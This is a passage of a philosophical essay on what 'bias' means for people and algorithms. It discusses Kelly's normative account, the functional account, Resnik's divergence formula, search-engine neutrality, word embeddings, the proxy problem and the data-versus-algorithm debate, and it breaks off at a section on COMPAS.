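Philosophers also disagree about whether people who reason well from bad evidence can be biased. In the abstract of the talk, Kelly says that someone can be biased because of their social environment even if their thinking works impeccably, and that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased in the bad sense. An example might be someone whose only newspapers all exaggerate crime. Believing the papers leads this person to overestimate crime, but disbelieving them without any contrary evidence would be irrational. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects Kelly's idea. People once had good evidence that the sun went round the earth, and the reviewer does not think they were biased for believing it. The reviewer thinks that truth is the aim of belief, but that the norm is only to follow the evidence.

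The reviewer has a point about people, whom we tend to excuse for honest mistakes, but Kelly's inclusion of accuracy among the norms seems more useful for algorithms. A hiring model that has learned perfectly from its recruiters' verdicts has followed its evidence, so by the reviewer's norm it would be free of epistemic bias, however unreliable the verdicts were. Applicants who lose a job because of the model's errors have little reason to care whether those errors were excusable.

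### Is there a neutral sense of "bias"?

Kelly's definition also has the opposite problem, that some biases seem to break no norm. For example, most people see a bump when they look at a flat disc that is pale at the top and fades to dark at the bottom. If the page is turned upside down, they see a hollow. The pattern of light that reaches the eye could come from a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below, or ink on flat paper. Human vision resolves this ambiguity by working as if light comes from above, which it usually does. Johnson remarks that a deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the sea floor would probably see the bumps and hollows the other way round.

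Vision scientists call this assumption a bias. It leads people to misjudge the disc on the page, but without some assumption like it they could hardly see depth at all, and it would be strange to say that their eyes ought to work differently.

Kelly handles such cases by distinguishing two senses of "biased". In the pejorative sense, calling someone biased criticises them for departing from a genuine norm. In the non-pejorative sense, the word is not a criticism. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands on each face equally often, but no genuine norm requires coins to be fair. Antony points out that stage magicians use biased coins to delight an audience, and that it is wrong only to bet with one against people who assume it is fair.

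In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against Kelly's distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses of "bias". Kelly uses the distinction twice in the book, first to deal with counterexamples to the main theory and then to answer sceptics about the external world. The sceptic says that we cannot know we aren't living in a simulation, because our experience would be the same if we were. Kelly concedes that we are biased against that possibility but maintains that we know it is false. Berker argues that the distinction fails in both places, and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all.

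If Berker is right, Kelly can't call the coin and the eye biased in a harmless sense, and must either find some fault in them or deny that they are biased. Kelly replied in the same journal with *In Defense of Bias* (2025), which offers an account of non-pejorative biases and disputes that every non-evaluative use of the word "bias" is a misuse.

Kelly seems to be right about usage. The statistician's formula for bias is non-evaluative, as is the engineer's term "inductive bias", and it would be odd to tell two disciplines that they are misusing a term they have carefully defined. "Bias" also meant a slant before it meant a prejudice, so they did not take a word for prejudice and remove the blame. A weaker form of Berker's suspicion is harder to dismiss, namely that the technical terms may be separate words that only share a spelling with the ordinary one. If so, it would be a mistake to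 seek a single theory of everything called "bias".

### The functional account

Johnson and Antony do think a single theory is possible, and they build it on the kind of case that is difficult for Kelly. They start from underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one answer. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 will probably say 16, because each number is double the last. But the rule n² − n + 2 also produces 2, 4 and 8, and its next number is 14. The three numbers fit both rules equally well. People choose 16 because they already preferred simple rules before they saw the numbers.

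Antony takes the general point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that infinitely many hypotheses are consistent with any finite amount of data. David Hume made an earlier version of the point when he argued that we cannot have learned from experience to expect the future to resemble the past, because experience is evidence of what will happen only for someone who already expects that resemblance. Children learning to speak are another example. By about the age of four, they master a grammar from a sample of speech that fits many grammars, and Noam Chomsky concluded that they must be born with something that rules out most of the others.

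On the functional account, a bias is anything that regularly leads a system to a definite answer when the evidence leaves the question open. Johnson defines biases as "non-evidential assumptions that systematically limit the inductive hypothesis space to a tractable size". The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had already argued in 1980 that learning programs need such assumptions. Error and unfairness are not part of Johnson's definition. Johnson's slogan is that bias exists "anywhere induction does", where induction is any reasoning that goes beyond what the evidence strictly proves.

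Mary's evaluators all go from the fact that she is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Mr T does so because of an explicit belief about women, Ms O because of an unconscious association, and MatGPT because it measures how closely an application resembles those of past successes, who were mostly men. The bias is the step from input to output, which a belief, an association or a calculation can produce.

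This explains why a search for bias can find nothing. Johnson gives the example of a chess player who thinks carefully about each move but never notices a habit of bringing the queen out early. The habit is real, though it isn't one of the player's thoughts. Similarly, an inspector who reads every line of MatGPT's code may find nothing about women. It also explains why a remedy that works on one bias fails on another. Johnson suggests that argument can weaken a biased belief, while a bias in perception needs repeated exposure to people who don't fit the stereotype. Refuting Mr T's books would not change Ms O's impressions, and it certainly would not change MatGPT.

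Johnson adds a fourth evaluator, Dr R, who considers only standardised test scores and deliberately avoids any information about gender. Mary did badly on the tests, so Dr R rejects her. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks one could argue that Dr R's method is a form of gender bias, even though it appears impartial. The argument depends on how the scores relate to the society that produced them, not on what Dr R thinks. One can describe that relation without judging it. Still, people look for a connection between test scores and gender, rather than height, because they already think gender matters.

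The main objection comes from Kelly. *In Defense of Bias* argues that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. A basketball referee who supports the home team might see one of its players commit an obvious foul and not call it. The referee knows exactly what happened, so the evidence leaves nothing open. Defenders of the functional account could reply that evidence never strictly proves anything, so the referee's eyes might have been mistaken even here. That is true, but it applies equally to the fouls the referee does call, so it cannot explain what is wrong with ignoring this one. They might instead say that it was still open what to do about the foul, but the rules of basketball settle that.

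So the functional account has difficulty with people who know the right answer but don't act on it. This matters less for a program like MatGPT, whose only assessment of Mary is the score it produces.

### If bias is everywhere, what is the complaint?

Antony came to this question from feminist philosophy. Starting in the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that male dominance had distorted work in many academic fields. Some then attacked the ideal of objectivity, arguing that all human knowledge comes from some limited position and that nobody can have a "view from nowhere". But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to see what is wrong with men being partial. Antony calls this the Bias Paradox.

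The functional account strengthens the paradox. If Mr T, MatGPT and the human eye are all biased, and nothing could learn without bias, then calling MatGPT biased is not a criticism. Johnson acknowledges that a neutral theory of bias needs an additional theory to separate good biases from bad ones.

Antony argues that bad biases are ordinary, useful habits of mind at work in the wrong environment. People readily treat the members of a group as sharing a hidden nature. In one experiment that Antony cites, children who heard that "Rosie is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect the same of others than children who heard that Rosie eats carrots whenever she can. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. The habit is sensible with ticks, because the disease is serious and precautions are easy. But when people see a religious or ethnic minority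 as alien, the same habit can lead them to form a belief about all its members from the crimes of a very few. Antony's example is the attitudes of white Americans towards Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

However, the phrase "wrong environment" covers two different situations. A flat picture is the wrong environment for the eye because the eye's assumption leads to a false conclusion there. Antony also discusses true generalisations, such as the claim that elite universities have few women scientists because most women put family before career. Antony accepts that the generalisation about women's priorities is probably true as a statistic, but objects that unjust conditions helped to make it true and that offering it as an explanation hides those conditions. MatGPT could similarly have accurate records of a profession that kept women out. Identifying what is wrong with that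 profession requires a view about justice, not just more careful measurement. The functional account therefore leaves the norm out of its definition of bias but needs it here to describe the environment as wrong.

Antony also treats a bias towards the conclusion one wants to be true as bad, without blaming the environment. The preference for simple rules has helped people make successful predictions, whereas wishful thinking has no such record and is right only by accident. This is why Antony thinks tobacco companies should not pay for research into the effects of smoking, and recommends that no single group control an inquiry, so that the participants' interests don't all favour the same conclusion. The advice is good, but it means that the wrong environment cannot fully explain what makes a bias bad.

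Waters and Honenberger define bias as a broken symmetry, so they also have to explain when it is bad, and they offer a fuller list of reasons. A bias can be unacceptable because it makes something less accurate, distributes resources unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of probability. They don't apply the list mechanically. For example, a model that predicts prostate cancer will raise more false alarms for men than for women, and they see nothing to correct in that. Accuracy, fairness and good reasoning are the sort of norms that Kelly put into the definition of bias, so the second theory that a neutral account needs may turn out to be much like Kelly's.

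### A formula for language models

The same thing happens when someone tries to define bias mathematically. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, begins with a definition that involves no norm. A system assigns a probability to each output it might produce. One can compare its probabilities when it ignores the input with its probabilities after it has taken the input into account. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, measures how far apart these are:

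D = Σ P(output | input) × log₂ [P(output | input) / P(output)]

The sum is over all possible outputs, and D is zero when the input makes no difference. Resnik defines bias as the inverse, 1/D, so the less the input changes what a system would have done anyway, the more biased the system is.

Suppose an admissions program accepts 20% of applicants overall, but raises Mary's chance to 80% after processing her excellent application. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, which gives a bias of about 0.8. The bias would be higher if the application had raised her chance by less.

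| Mary's chance after the program reads her application | Divergence | Bias (1/D) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0 | infinite |

This captures the ordinary idea of bias as a closed mind that no evidence can change, but not the idea of bias as favoring one group over another. If equal numbers of men and women apply to a program that gives every man a 39% chance and every woman a 1% chance, based only on sex, its overall rate is still 20%, and its bias is about 3.8 for women and 7.3 for men. A lottery that gave everyone a 20% chance would have infinite bias. By this formula, the sexist program is much less biased than the lottery because its decisions depend on something about the applicant.

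Resnik does not offer the formula as a measure of harm, and says that the real question is what we mean by "harmful". A second formula is meant to address that. It compares the system's output when it uses all its information with its output when it has to do without anything that is "normatively unacceptable" to use, such as information about protected groups. If one removes gender from the sexist program, a woman's chance rises from 1% to 20%, and the divergence between these is about 0.26. For the lottery it is zero, since the lottery never used gender. That is the right order, provided that a larger divergence means more harm. (The published formula takes the inverse here too, which would give the lottery infinite harmful bias. This must be a slip, because Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which outputs arise from unacceptable uses of information.)

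The instruction to remove unacceptable information reintroduces a norm, because the mathematics does not identify which information is unacceptable. An employer hiring an accountant might remove a line about political campaigning, while a party hiring an organiser might keep it. The same formula would then give them different results for the same model.

Resnik argues that language models cannot derive the missing norm from the statistics of text, and illustrates this with three statements about nurses. Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. Nurses are likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. Nurses are likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion, which also happens to be true, but a party guest who relied on it, and more readily assumed that the women in dresses were nurses than that the men in suits were, would give offence. In a large body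 of text, "nurse" often appears near "hospital" and often near "she". These are the same kind of pattern, and their frequency doesn't show which one is acceptable to rely on.

A chatbot can explain the difference if asked, but Resnik replies that a model may give the right answer without using it, and cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect. This is evidence that models can fail to apply what they say, not that they always do, and Resnik admits having no proof that models fail to encode the distinction. The argument about norms depends only on the weaker point that how often a pattern occurs in text is not in itself a reason for or against relying on it.

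### Rival theories or different questions?

Johnson thinks that the two theories complement each other. The functional account explains what good and bad biases have in common, and Kelly's explains what makes the bad ones bad. Both apply to Buridan's ass, the donkey that has no reason to prefer either of two identical bales. If it systematically chooses one, it both breaks the symmetry and settles an open question. Psychology has had a similar division. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied mental shortcuts as sources of systematic error, while Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such shortcuts are often efficient ways of coping with a complicated world.

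Kelly's reply in *In Defense of Bias* seems less willing to assign the two theories different tasks. They do conflict if each is meant to identify which things are biases. Most people would call a referee who ignores an obvious foul biased, though ignoring it breaks a norm and settles no open question. Vision scientists also call the eye biased, though it settles an open question without breaking a norm. Neither theory therefore gets all the cases right unless it borrows from the other.

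There is less conflict over what to do about MatGPT. To learn why the program rejects Mary, an engineer has to find the assumption that leads from its records to its verdict, and can do so without deciding whether the verdict is wrong. Kelly's account helps little with this, because two programs can depart from the same norm by the same amount for different reasons. But Mary's complaint is that the program should have judged her differently, and even a thorough description of the assumption does not establish that.

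Bias can therefore be defined without a norm, though probably not without some point of comparison. Waters and Honenberger observe that a learning system is biased in the engineer's sense only relative to all the hypotheses that fit the data alone. If one also considers what people already know about the subject, the same choice may be unbiased, because it reflects real differences between the hypotheses. The comparison does not set a norm, since nobody is obliged to treat every hypothesis that fits the data as equally good, and a person who guesses 16 instead of 14 has done nothing wrong.

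The functional account makes it too easy to prove that a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage is biased. Research cannot settle how to weigh the gains against the losses, so any definite recommendation, including the critic's preferred one, goes beyond the evidence and is biased in the functional sense. To make a complaint, the critic has to name a norm that the chatbot broke, and if Kelly is right, people who like the chatbot's answer will often deny that it broke one.

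## Can an algorithm extract information from data without taking sides?

A program that adds nothing to what its data contain cannot learn, as Tom Mitchell argued in 1980. Yet Peters's definition of algorithmic bias begins with the idea that a biased algorithm does more than neutrally extract information from data, which suggests that an unbiased algorithm would add nothing.

### Eight kinds of applicant

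Mitchell, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A small hiring problem shows why every learning program needs such a basis. Suppose the program knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a degree, whether they have experience, and whether they have campaigned for a political party. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule marks each kind as suitable or unsuitable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The recruiters have so far judged five kinds.

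| Degree | Experience | Campaigned | Recruiters' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Suitable |
| Yes | No | No | Suitable |
| No | Yes | No | Unsuitable |
| No | No | No | Unsuitable |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suitable |
| Yes | No | Yes | None yet |
| No | Yes | Yes | None yet |
| No | No | Yes | None yet |

The program can discard every rule that conflicts with one of the five verdicts. The remaining rules differ only in how they fill the three gaps, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do that. For each gap, four of the eight rules give "suitable" and four give "unsuitable". The five verdicts therefore give the program no reason to prefer either answer for any new kind of applicant.

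Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general result by counting. If there are n possible cases and k possible labels, and the program has seen m cases, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules still fit, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular label to any particular unseen case. Here n is 8, k is 2 and m is 5, so 8 rules fit and 4 of them give each label to any unseen case. More examples don't break the tie between labels. After seven verdicts, two rules still fit, and they give different verdicts for the eighth kind of applicant. A program that treats all the rules that fit as equally good can only repeat the verdicts it has seen.

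Now suppose the program considers only rules that depend on a single feature. Only one such rule fits all five verdicts: applicants with a degree are suitable and the rest are not. That rule also fills all three gaps. The restriction to single-feature rules is a bias in Mitchell's sense, because it did not come from the verdicts. Without it, or something like it, the program could not have filled the gaps.

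A different program might start with a presumption against campaigners and learn the rule that all applicants need a degree and campaigners also need experience. This rule also fits all five verdicts, but it rejects a campaigner who has a degree and no experience, whom the single-feature rule accepts. The recruiters' record isn't enough to determine which program is right.

### Can experience supply the assumption?

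Defending the single-feature restriction on the grounds that it worked in earlier hiring problems assumes that the next problem will resemble them. That assumption is another generalisation, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to it. However many problems one has solved completely, every possible answer to the next one remains consistent with them.

They illustrate this with a model of evolution in which an infinite population of creatures is born, each with a fixed rule for responding to whatever it meets. The creatures face one test a day, and those that respond wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have responded correctly to three tests. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection produces creatures that can cope with something new only if some rules were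 more common than others from the start.

This is less damaging to machine learning than it sounds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a related theorem, which says that every learning program, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, is right on exactly 50% of unseen cases. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the built-in assumptions of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are well suited to that structure. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science in Munich, also objects to the averaging. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg points out that giving every conceivable problem equal weight amounts to assuming that the world is completely random, and that nobody could learn anything in a random world.

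This objection doesn't defeat Mitchell's argument, because the argument doesn't average over anything. It shows that a program needs some assumption beyond its data, but not whether that assumption is a good one. A sufficiently general assumption might hardly count as adding anything. Sterkenburg considers this possibility for programs that start from a set of probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. Philosophers generally accept that there is no universal starting point for such programs. If there were, a program that used it could perhaps be said merely to extract what is in its data. The usual candidate for a universal starting point is a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a version of it, but concede that how simple a rule looks depends on the language used to describe it, so almost any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity.

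### Are the assumptions political?

Every algorithm needs assumptions that the data don't supply, but this does not by itself show that every algorithm has social or political values built into it. Johnson argues for something close to that stronger claim in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which holds that values affect the choices engineers make about an algorithm's internal design, as well as its data and the decisions people base on its output.

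Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, evidence alone doesn't settle which conclusion to draw, so scientists also rely on standards such as simplicity or agreement with accepted theories. Second, choosing or applying those standards can depend on social and political values, even though the standards seem purely intellectual. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as typical made the research simpler, and women took doses that were too high as a result.

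Sterkenburg replies that beliefs about the subject can often fill the gap, without any general standard. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. They built in the assumption that a feature worth looking for in one part of an image, such as a short edge, is probably worth looking for elsewhere in the image too. They adopted this belief about shapes because they thought it would make the network more accurate. They made other choices for convenience. For example, they used the average squared error because the obvious measure of error, the share of digits misread, doesn't suit the calculations that train a network.

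Sterkenburg accepts that considerations other than truth always play some part, and doubts that the design of a learning algorithm can be cleanly separated from decisions about what it is for. Johnson illustrates the connection with a program that detects human shapes. People would tolerate more mistakes from it if it switched on an office light than if it stopped a car. But concern for pedestrians is an ethical value that isn't obviously tied to any political party, and ease of calculation is hardly an ethical value at all.

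The two hiring programs differ in the same way. Both must go beyond the recruiters' verdicts, but the program that considers only single-feature rules treats campaigning the same way it treats degrees and experience, while the suspicious program singles out campaigners. So an algorithm can fail to extract information neutrally without taking a political side.

### Ranking pages when no order is correct

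An algorithm also has to turn what it has learned into results, such as a ranking or a score. In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and a British price-comparison site called Foundem dropped from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. It stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, began campaigning for "search neutrality" and became the first complainants in a case that ended with the European Union fining Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service.

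The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown starts from this case in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) and proposes that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. By this definition, a tour guide who is supposed to show visitors the local sights but keeps taking them to shops that pay a commission is not neutral. A photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes is not neutral either, though few people would object to it.

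An algorithm's aim here means the purpose of that kind of algorithm, which may differ from what its owner wants. Google wants to make money, but that isn't part of a search engine's task, which most writers on the subject take to be finding relevant pages. On that view, a search engine is neutral only if relevance is the only thing that affects the order of its results.

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can extract information from data without taking sides. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the search engine has two pages to rank. The first explains in detail how hurricanes form, and discusses an unremarkable hurricane called Hortense and the nature of forest fires. The second is brief, and deals with Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second covers a more prominent hurricane and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes.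 Which page is more relevant depends on how much informativeness, prominence and similarity each count, and the idea of relevance doesn't settle that. The search engine still has to put one page first, so something other than relevance has to determine the order.

Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that banks were where the money was. The priest and Sutton would want different pages from the same search. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that would settle how much weight to give a famous storm relative to a detailed explanation.

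Choosing the weights at random doesn't help either. Suppose two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, and a newspaper has room to interview one of them. If it draws one of the six names from a hat, each candidate has the same chance, but a Republican gets the interview four times out of six. If it tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name from that party, the parties have the same chance, but each Democrat has a chance of 1/4 and each Republican only 1/8. The newspaper can't be neutral between candidates and between parties at the same time, so it has to choose one before it draws.

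Some philosophers think one can always compare things of this kind overall, even when they are good in different respects. The argument requires only some cases in which one can't. A company could also let users set the weights themselves with sliders, which would at least replace its values with theirs. But most people would presumably never move the sliders, and the company would have to choose the default settings.

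The same problem arises outside search. A hiring program that ranks people by qualification needs a rule for weighing experience against education. In another of Phillips-Brown's examples, a program sorts children in foster care by the risk of abuse if they return to their families. The aim of separating high risk from medium risk doesn't determine whether "high" starts at 10%, 21% or 50%. And a program that combines a defendant's risk of committing a crime and risk of missing their court date into one score needs a rule for how much each risk counts.

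### Overriding and supplementing

Phillips-Brown argues that the Raffs could have a case even if no search engine is neutral, because an outside value can either override a search engine's aim or supplement it. It overrides the aim when it causes a less relevant page to rank above a more relevant one. It supplements the aim when neither page is more relevant overall and the value breaks the tie. Some supplementing is unavoidable, but overriding can always be avoided. The EU alleged that Google had ranked its own shopping pages above other companies' more relevant ones, which Google could have refrained from doing.

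Phillips-Brown's terms "overriding bias" and "supplementing bias" don't imply that anyone has done wrong. A search engine that refuses to show images of child abuse to people who look for them overrides relevance, and it should. If relevance doesn't settle whether pages about suicide methods or pages that discourage suicide should rank higher, a search engine that puts the discouraging ones first supplements relevance with the aim of protecting life. A perfectly neutral system could also do harm. In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned whether YouTube's recommendations had helped videos that favoured the terrorist group ISIS. Justice Clarence Thomas asked whether an algorithm was neutral if it treated ISIS videos exactly as it treated videos about pilaf from Uzbekistan. On Phillips-Brown's account it might well be, if its aim is to give users what interests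 them, but people could still want YouTube to stop it from recommending ISIS videos.

The distinction also provides an answer to the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote in 2014 that accusing a search algorithm of bias implies that there is an unbiased judgement of relevance for it to depart from. Gillespie argued that no such judgement is available, so "disputes over algorithmic evaluations have no solid ground to fall back on". Phillips-Brown replies that such judgements are often available. For someone who searches for the basketball player LeBron James, pages about him are more relevant than a philosophy lecturer's home page, however one weighs the different considerations. An algorithm that ranked the lecturer's page first would be biased relative to a standard that nobody disputes.

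Gillespie has a better point about pages that no one can rank by relevance alone. Ranking them requires other values, so it makes sense to object to the values the operator chose, since it could have chosen others, but not to its using any at all. This is more precise than the usual reply to the claim that bias is everywhere, which is that some biases are worse than others, because it identifies an objection that is always confused without dismissing the others.

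### When may a disadvantaged party complain?

Technology companies often promise neutrality when accused of political favouritism. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". Phillips-Brown thinks this can't be true if it means that only relevance affects the results, but it could mean something more modest. A system has global neutrality if no outside values of any kind affect its results, and local neutrality if no values of some particular kind do. Google could be locally neutral about politics, in that it doesn't try to help or harm any party or cause, even though other values affect its rankings.

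Local neutrality is possible, but it doesn't answer every complaint. Phillips-Brown imagines a small party, the P Party, that struggles to get public attention. A search engine weights prominence heavily, for reasons unconnected with politics, so pages about the P Party rank low and the party becomes even harder to notice. Pages about another party, the Q Party, rank low because they are less relevant however the factors are weighted. The table shows invented marks out of ten for each party's page and for a larger rival's.

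| Page about | Informativeness | Prominence | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P Party | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Larger rival | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Q Party | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The rival's page comes first when the weights are equal, and the P Party's comes first when informativeness gets more weight. The P Party can therefore say that the operator could just as well have used weights that didn't put it at a disadvantage. The Q Party can't say this, because its page comes last whatever the weights are.

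The P Party's complaint deserves an answer, even if it isn't justified. If the operator changed the weights, the rival would drop to second place and could make the same complaint. Phillips-Brown suspects that every choice of weights gives somebody a political advantage. The operator therefore owes both parties a reason for its choice, such as evidence that most users prefer detailed pages. An assurance that it wasn't trying to help anyone doesn't explain why it chose those weights.

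Two search engines could also use identical weights and produce identical rankings, while only one was locally neutral. One operator might have chosen the weights because users liked the results, and the other to push the P Party down the rankings. An outsider who compares rankings can measure the party's disadvantage but may never learn the motive.

The Q Party has no complaint about its low mark so long as the marks are right and relevance is the proper aim. But if the engine judges informativeness partly by how many other sites link to a page, and newspapers have long refused to link to the Q Party, the low mark may reflect how others have treated the party, not just how informative its page is.

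### Is an accurate mirror biased?

People who build AI systems sometimes say that their programs only reflect society. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published an influential study in *Science* of what such programs reflect. They examined word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a huge collection of text, in this case from the web. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured whether the lists for one group of words were closer to the lists for pleasant words or unpleasant ones.

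Flower names were closer to pleasant words and insect names to unpleasant ones. Names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. Nobody had programmed these associations. The researchers then measured how strongly the embeddings associated each of 50 occupations with women, and compared this to the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women. The correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

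Embeddings learned from what people write reflect the world only where people write accurately about it, so the results for names and for occupations need different treatment. Women are a small minority in some of those jobs, so the embeddings reflected a fact about employment. The high correlation shows that they put the jobs in roughly the right order, though they may have exaggerated the differences. There is no such fact behind the results for names, because nobody could say what it would mean for a name to be accurately unpleasant. Those results reflected the attitudes of people who write on the web, or at least their habits of association.

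There is a good case that an accurate prediction of fact is never biased, because a forecast is about what will happen, whether or not it should. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a poor district will have twice as many heart attacks next year as a rich one. The difference may be thoroughly unjust, but if a health service lowered the figure for the sake of equality, it would send too few ambulances to the people who had already been wronged. The accurate figure is also the best evidence of the injustice. On this view, the unfairness lies in the society, and perhaps in what officials do with the forecast, but not in the forecast itself.

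This seems right about the heart attacks, but it is harder to apply when a prediction is used to judge someone. A hiring program usually counts as accurate if it agrees with some record, which may show recruiters' opinions rather than how well anyone worked. People the program rejects don't get the job, so nobody finds out how well they would have done. The program could therefore be accurate about everyone the firm hired and badly wrong about those it turned away, and the firm's figures would still look excellent.

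### Dr R and the proxy problem

A program that relies on proxies can reproduce a bias that nobody built into it, even if its data are sound. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. Prejudiced engineers and careless data collection can also bias a program, but Johnson thinks bias from unjust social patterns is the most persistent kind, because each step in the analysis looks reasonable to the engineer.

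Johnson illustrates the problem with a human evaluator, Dr R, who ignores gender and admits students to a mathematics programme on test scores alone. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women of equal talent apply, and 600 of the men but only 300 of the women had access to coaching for the test. If 80% of those with coaching pass and 40% of those without it do, regardless of gender, then 640 men (480 + 160) and 520 women (240 + 280) pass. Dr R therefore admits 64% of the men and 52% of the women without knowing any applicant's gender.

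Whether Dr R's method is accurate depends on what the coaching did. If it taught only tricks for passing the test, the scores overrate the applicants who had it, and Dr R turns away women who would have done as well as the men. In that case, the method can't be defended on the grounds that it predicts accurately. If the coaching taught mathematics that students need later, the scores predict success correctly, and a woman who missed the coaching is less likely to finish the degree.

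Johnson's argument that Dr R's method is gender-biased applies to both versions, since unequal access to coaching explains the women's lower scores in each. A defender of accurate prediction will say that in the second version the wrong happened before anyone applied, and that Dr R merely detected its effects. Both can be right about the facts. The method has no statistical bias, but it departs from the moral standard that women should not lose university places because others denied them coaching. They disagree about whether that standard applies to Dr R or only to whoever decided who got coaching, and pass rates cannot settle that question.

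Removing the proxy would not be a simple remedy, because the test score carries information about who can do mathematics as well as who had coaching, and Dr R would lose both by ignoring it. An admissions office that wants to correct for the injustice could, for example, offer the coaching itself or take account of who had it. An engineer can't make those decisions by cleaning the data.

### Is the bias in the data or in the algorithm?

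In June 2020 a picture circulated on Twitter in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The program had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and LeCun wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was his best-known opponent in the argument that followed.

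Stinson attributes part of this disagreement to different meanings of the word "algorithm". Some people use it to mean pure mathematics, such as addition, which can't sensibly be called racist. Others mean a whole system in use, such as face recognition used by police, which can obviously be biased. Stinson uses it to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which falls between the two, and argues that algorithms in this sense can also be biased. For example, Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes by surname. There was nothing wrong with their data, and they could not have fixed the problem by changing it without renaming the pupils.

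LeCun was probably right that different photographs would have produced different faces. But many sharp faces are consistent with the same blurred one, and the program's designers chose to have it show only one, with no sign of doubt. With the same training data, they could have had it show ten possible faces, or a warning. Similarly, the two hiring programs learned from the same five verdicts but treat the same campaigner differently, so the data can't explain the difference.

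Stinson also separates where a bias is from who is responsible for it, which people who argue about data and algorithms tend to confuse. People can collect a skewed dataset without being careless, and well-meaning programmers can build an unsound model. Stinson thinks the Toronto boards may be a borderline case, since it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the delay. A 2016 study by Wu and Zhang that tried to detect criminals from photographs of their faces is a much clearer case of negligence. Wu and Zhang could have learned from plenty of published work that the idea was scientifically and morally suspect. The trouble began with their choice of problem, before anyone had collected data or designed an algorithm.

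### What is left to contrast with bias?

Peters's phrase about neutral extraction can't add much to a definition. If no program can learn without an assumption that its data don't supply, then every learning program does more than extract information neutrally, and the phrase doesn't distinguish biased programs from unbiased ones. The other parts of the definition, the normative standard and the unfair advantage, have to make that distinction.

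The phrase could make sense as a claim about particular values. "Political views play no role in how this program ranks applicants" can be true of one program and false of another, as it is of the two that learned from five verdicts. But the claim also has to specify the program's aim. A program that uses political views to rank accountants brings in a value from outside the aim of finding qualified people, while one that uses them to rank party organisers could be neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense.

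An algorithm's aim can itself be unfair, as Phillips-Brown acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose an employer asks for a program that ranks accountants by how unlikely they are to cause controversy. The program could put every campaigner at the bottom of the list without relying on any value outside that aim. It would be neutral with respect to its aim, so the campaigners' complaint would be about the aim.

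## Who chooses the standard when standards conflict?

Anyone who builds or buys a program has to decide what will count as success, and often no program can meet every reasonable standard at once. Danks and London described developers who must choose between predicting accurately and following a moral rule against using some feature. Statistical standards can also conflict. This became clear in a public argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend.

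### The dispute over COMPAS

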